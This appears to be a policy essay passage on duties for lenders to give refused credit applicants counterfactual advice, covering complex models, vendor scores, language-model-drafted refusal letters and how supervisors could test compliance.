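The last duty in the table would help people who can't qualify at all. When applicants could qualify, but only with great difficulty, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have the lender describe the easiest route and warn that it may be too hard. This is better than withholding the route, since the lender doesn't know what the applicant can manage. They also suggest counting these cases, because a high share would point to a wider problem. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that knowing which options are closed to them helps people plan.

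### Complex models and alternative data

These duties are harder to meet when a model uses hundreds of features, because explanation tools then often fail to find realistic changes that would get an applicant approved, as in tests by Blattner and colleagues. A law could excuse lenders when advice isn't feasible, as Minnesota's does, but this would reward them for choosing models they can't explain.

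It would help to make lenders distinguish between "no action would have been enough" and "we searched for an action that would have been enough and did not find one". The first is a claim about the model, and the lender should have to prove it. The second may only mean that the search was poor. If a lender had to report how often it sent each statement, a supervisor could see whether its model or its search method was leaving unusually many people without advice.

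Alternative data, such as shopping or rent records, raise a different problem. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that advice can carry judgements about how people should live, for instance by treating church donations as non-essential spending. A model that uses shopping data might produce the true counterfactual "If you had shopped elsewhere, we would have approved you." Shopping elsewhere would probably not make anyone more likely to repay. Still, a duty to give such explanations might have the useful effect of persuading a lender to stop using shopping data.

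### Scores from vendors

When a lender buys a score from a vendor, the lender knows its own cut-off and the vendor knows how it calculated the score, but neither knows both. A duty on either one alone would therefore not produce reliable advice.

The lender may not need to see the vendor's model, though. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) notes that some counterfactual methods need only a model's outputs, which a company can supply through an online interface. A lender could submit altered versions of an application and see which ones meet its cut-off. The law would have to require vendors to allow such queries, or lenders to buy only from vendors that do.

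Bauer and colleagues go further and propose giving the job of explaining decisions to an independent intermediary. It would hold the scoring model and its training data in confidence, and send each applicant a report with the main reasons and counterfactuals. Regulators would get a separate report on the model as a whole. Lenders could no longer choose a flattering counterfactual, and small lenders that depend on vendors and lack staff to explain their scores would get help.

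Without each lender's cut-off and other rules, the intermediary could explain only the score. It would also hold a lot of sensitive data in one place. Bauer and colleagues consider both a public agency, which might be slow and lack expertise, and a private company, which would have a conflict of interest if lenders paid it. Requiring vendors to answer test queries would be simpler and seems a better first step.

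Explanation duties can also affect which models companies choose. Bauer and colleagues report that SCHUFA uses only logistic regression and boosted trees, and describe this as part of a strategy to avoid having to disclose more sophisticated models in court. Lenders that owed applicants advice might similarly prefer models for which advice is easy to find, and those models could be less accurate.

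### When a language model writes the letter

A language model can turn a list of features into a readable letter, but it shouldn't decide the advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing but has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A small language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained only that the assets were over the limit. The family could reduce their assets, reapply, and be refused because of the home.

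The paper tested 20 language models on refusals under access-control and public-benefit rules. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 percent named no set of facts that the applicant could change to reverse the decision. The strongest models named enough facts in 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons, but that doesn't mean they described the right change to those facts.

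This failure is less likely with a points table, because strength on one feature can offset weakness on another. But a lender's rules outside the score work like the housing rules. Someone with both a recent bankruptcy and a low score gains nothing from advice about the score alone. It is safest to have ordinary software find and test the counterfactual, and to use the language model only to put it into words. The lender should then check that the wording matches the counterfactual that was tested.

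Advice is harder still if a language model helps make the decision, say by reading bank statements and judging whether an income looks stable. The lender cannot test the effect of "a more stable income", and the model may give different answers about the same file. The lender could instead have the model extract figures from the documents and pass them to a fixed scoring model. The lender could then alter the figures and run the score again. If the language model's judgement counts towards the decision, the lender should advise a change only if it leads to approval in repeated runs.

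### What researchers, consumer groups and banks want

*A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) proposes a legal right for refused applicants to learn the criteria and weightings behind the decision, partly so that they can improve their scores. The paper's surveys found public support for such a right.

How much this would help depends on what "weightings" means. The applicant with 180 points could work out how to qualify from the full points table, but not from general percentages. Lui and colleagues report that FICO gives amounts owed a weight of 30 percent, but an applicant who knows this still can't tell how much to repay. A model made of many decision trees has no fixed weight for each feature, so a duty to state the effect of a specific change would be clearer.

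Consumer groups have asked mainly for better explanations. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, recommended in a letter to the US Treasury that financial companies clearly and specifically explain any important adverse decision made by AI. It also asked regulators to clarify which uses require models that people can interpret directly. A later white paper from Consumer Reports (2026) proposes a standard that turns general consumer-protection principles into specific obligations for financial AI. The organization's 2025 survey found that 38 percent of Americans thought the risks of AI in financial services outweighed the benefits, while 23 percent thought the opposite.

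US law already largely promises refused borrowers a specific explanation. Like the law, the framework that FinRegLab drafted with large banks in 2026 covers the reasons for a refusal but not advice on how to qualify. Such recourse advice has more support among researchers than among the organisations that lobby over lending rules.

### How a supervisor could test compliance

A supervisor could take a sample of refusal letters and rerun the lender's test of each stated change, using the version of the model that refused the applicant and the lender's other rules. It could also:

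- Search for easier routes that the lender left out, especially if the advice favours the lender's own products.
- Run a separate search for applicants whom the lender told that no action would have been enough.
- Compare the results between demographic groups.

If lenders had to honour their advice, the supervisor would also check what happened to people who followed it and reapplied. The duty should require lenders to keep old versions of their models and rules, because these checks would be impossible without them.

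A supervisor with thousands of letters to review might want a language model to check the advice. The model would have to judge whether following the advice would work. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, language models that judged whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, including those that left the applicant with no way to succeed. A strong model that judged whether acting on the explanation would work spotted the failures. Testing the advice on the lender's actual decision model is more reliable than using a language model.

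The supervisor would need a separate test for the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an auditor has to justify which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The supervisor could require lenders to record these choices before seeing the results, which would make it harder for lenders to pick a test that their notices happen to pass.

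*Pramana* (2026) proposes attaching to each stated reason a check that the applicant or an examiner can rerun on the underlying data. The check could confirm that the applicant was using 60 percent of their card limits, but it would not by itself show that card use was a main reason for the refusal or that lower balances would have changed the decision.
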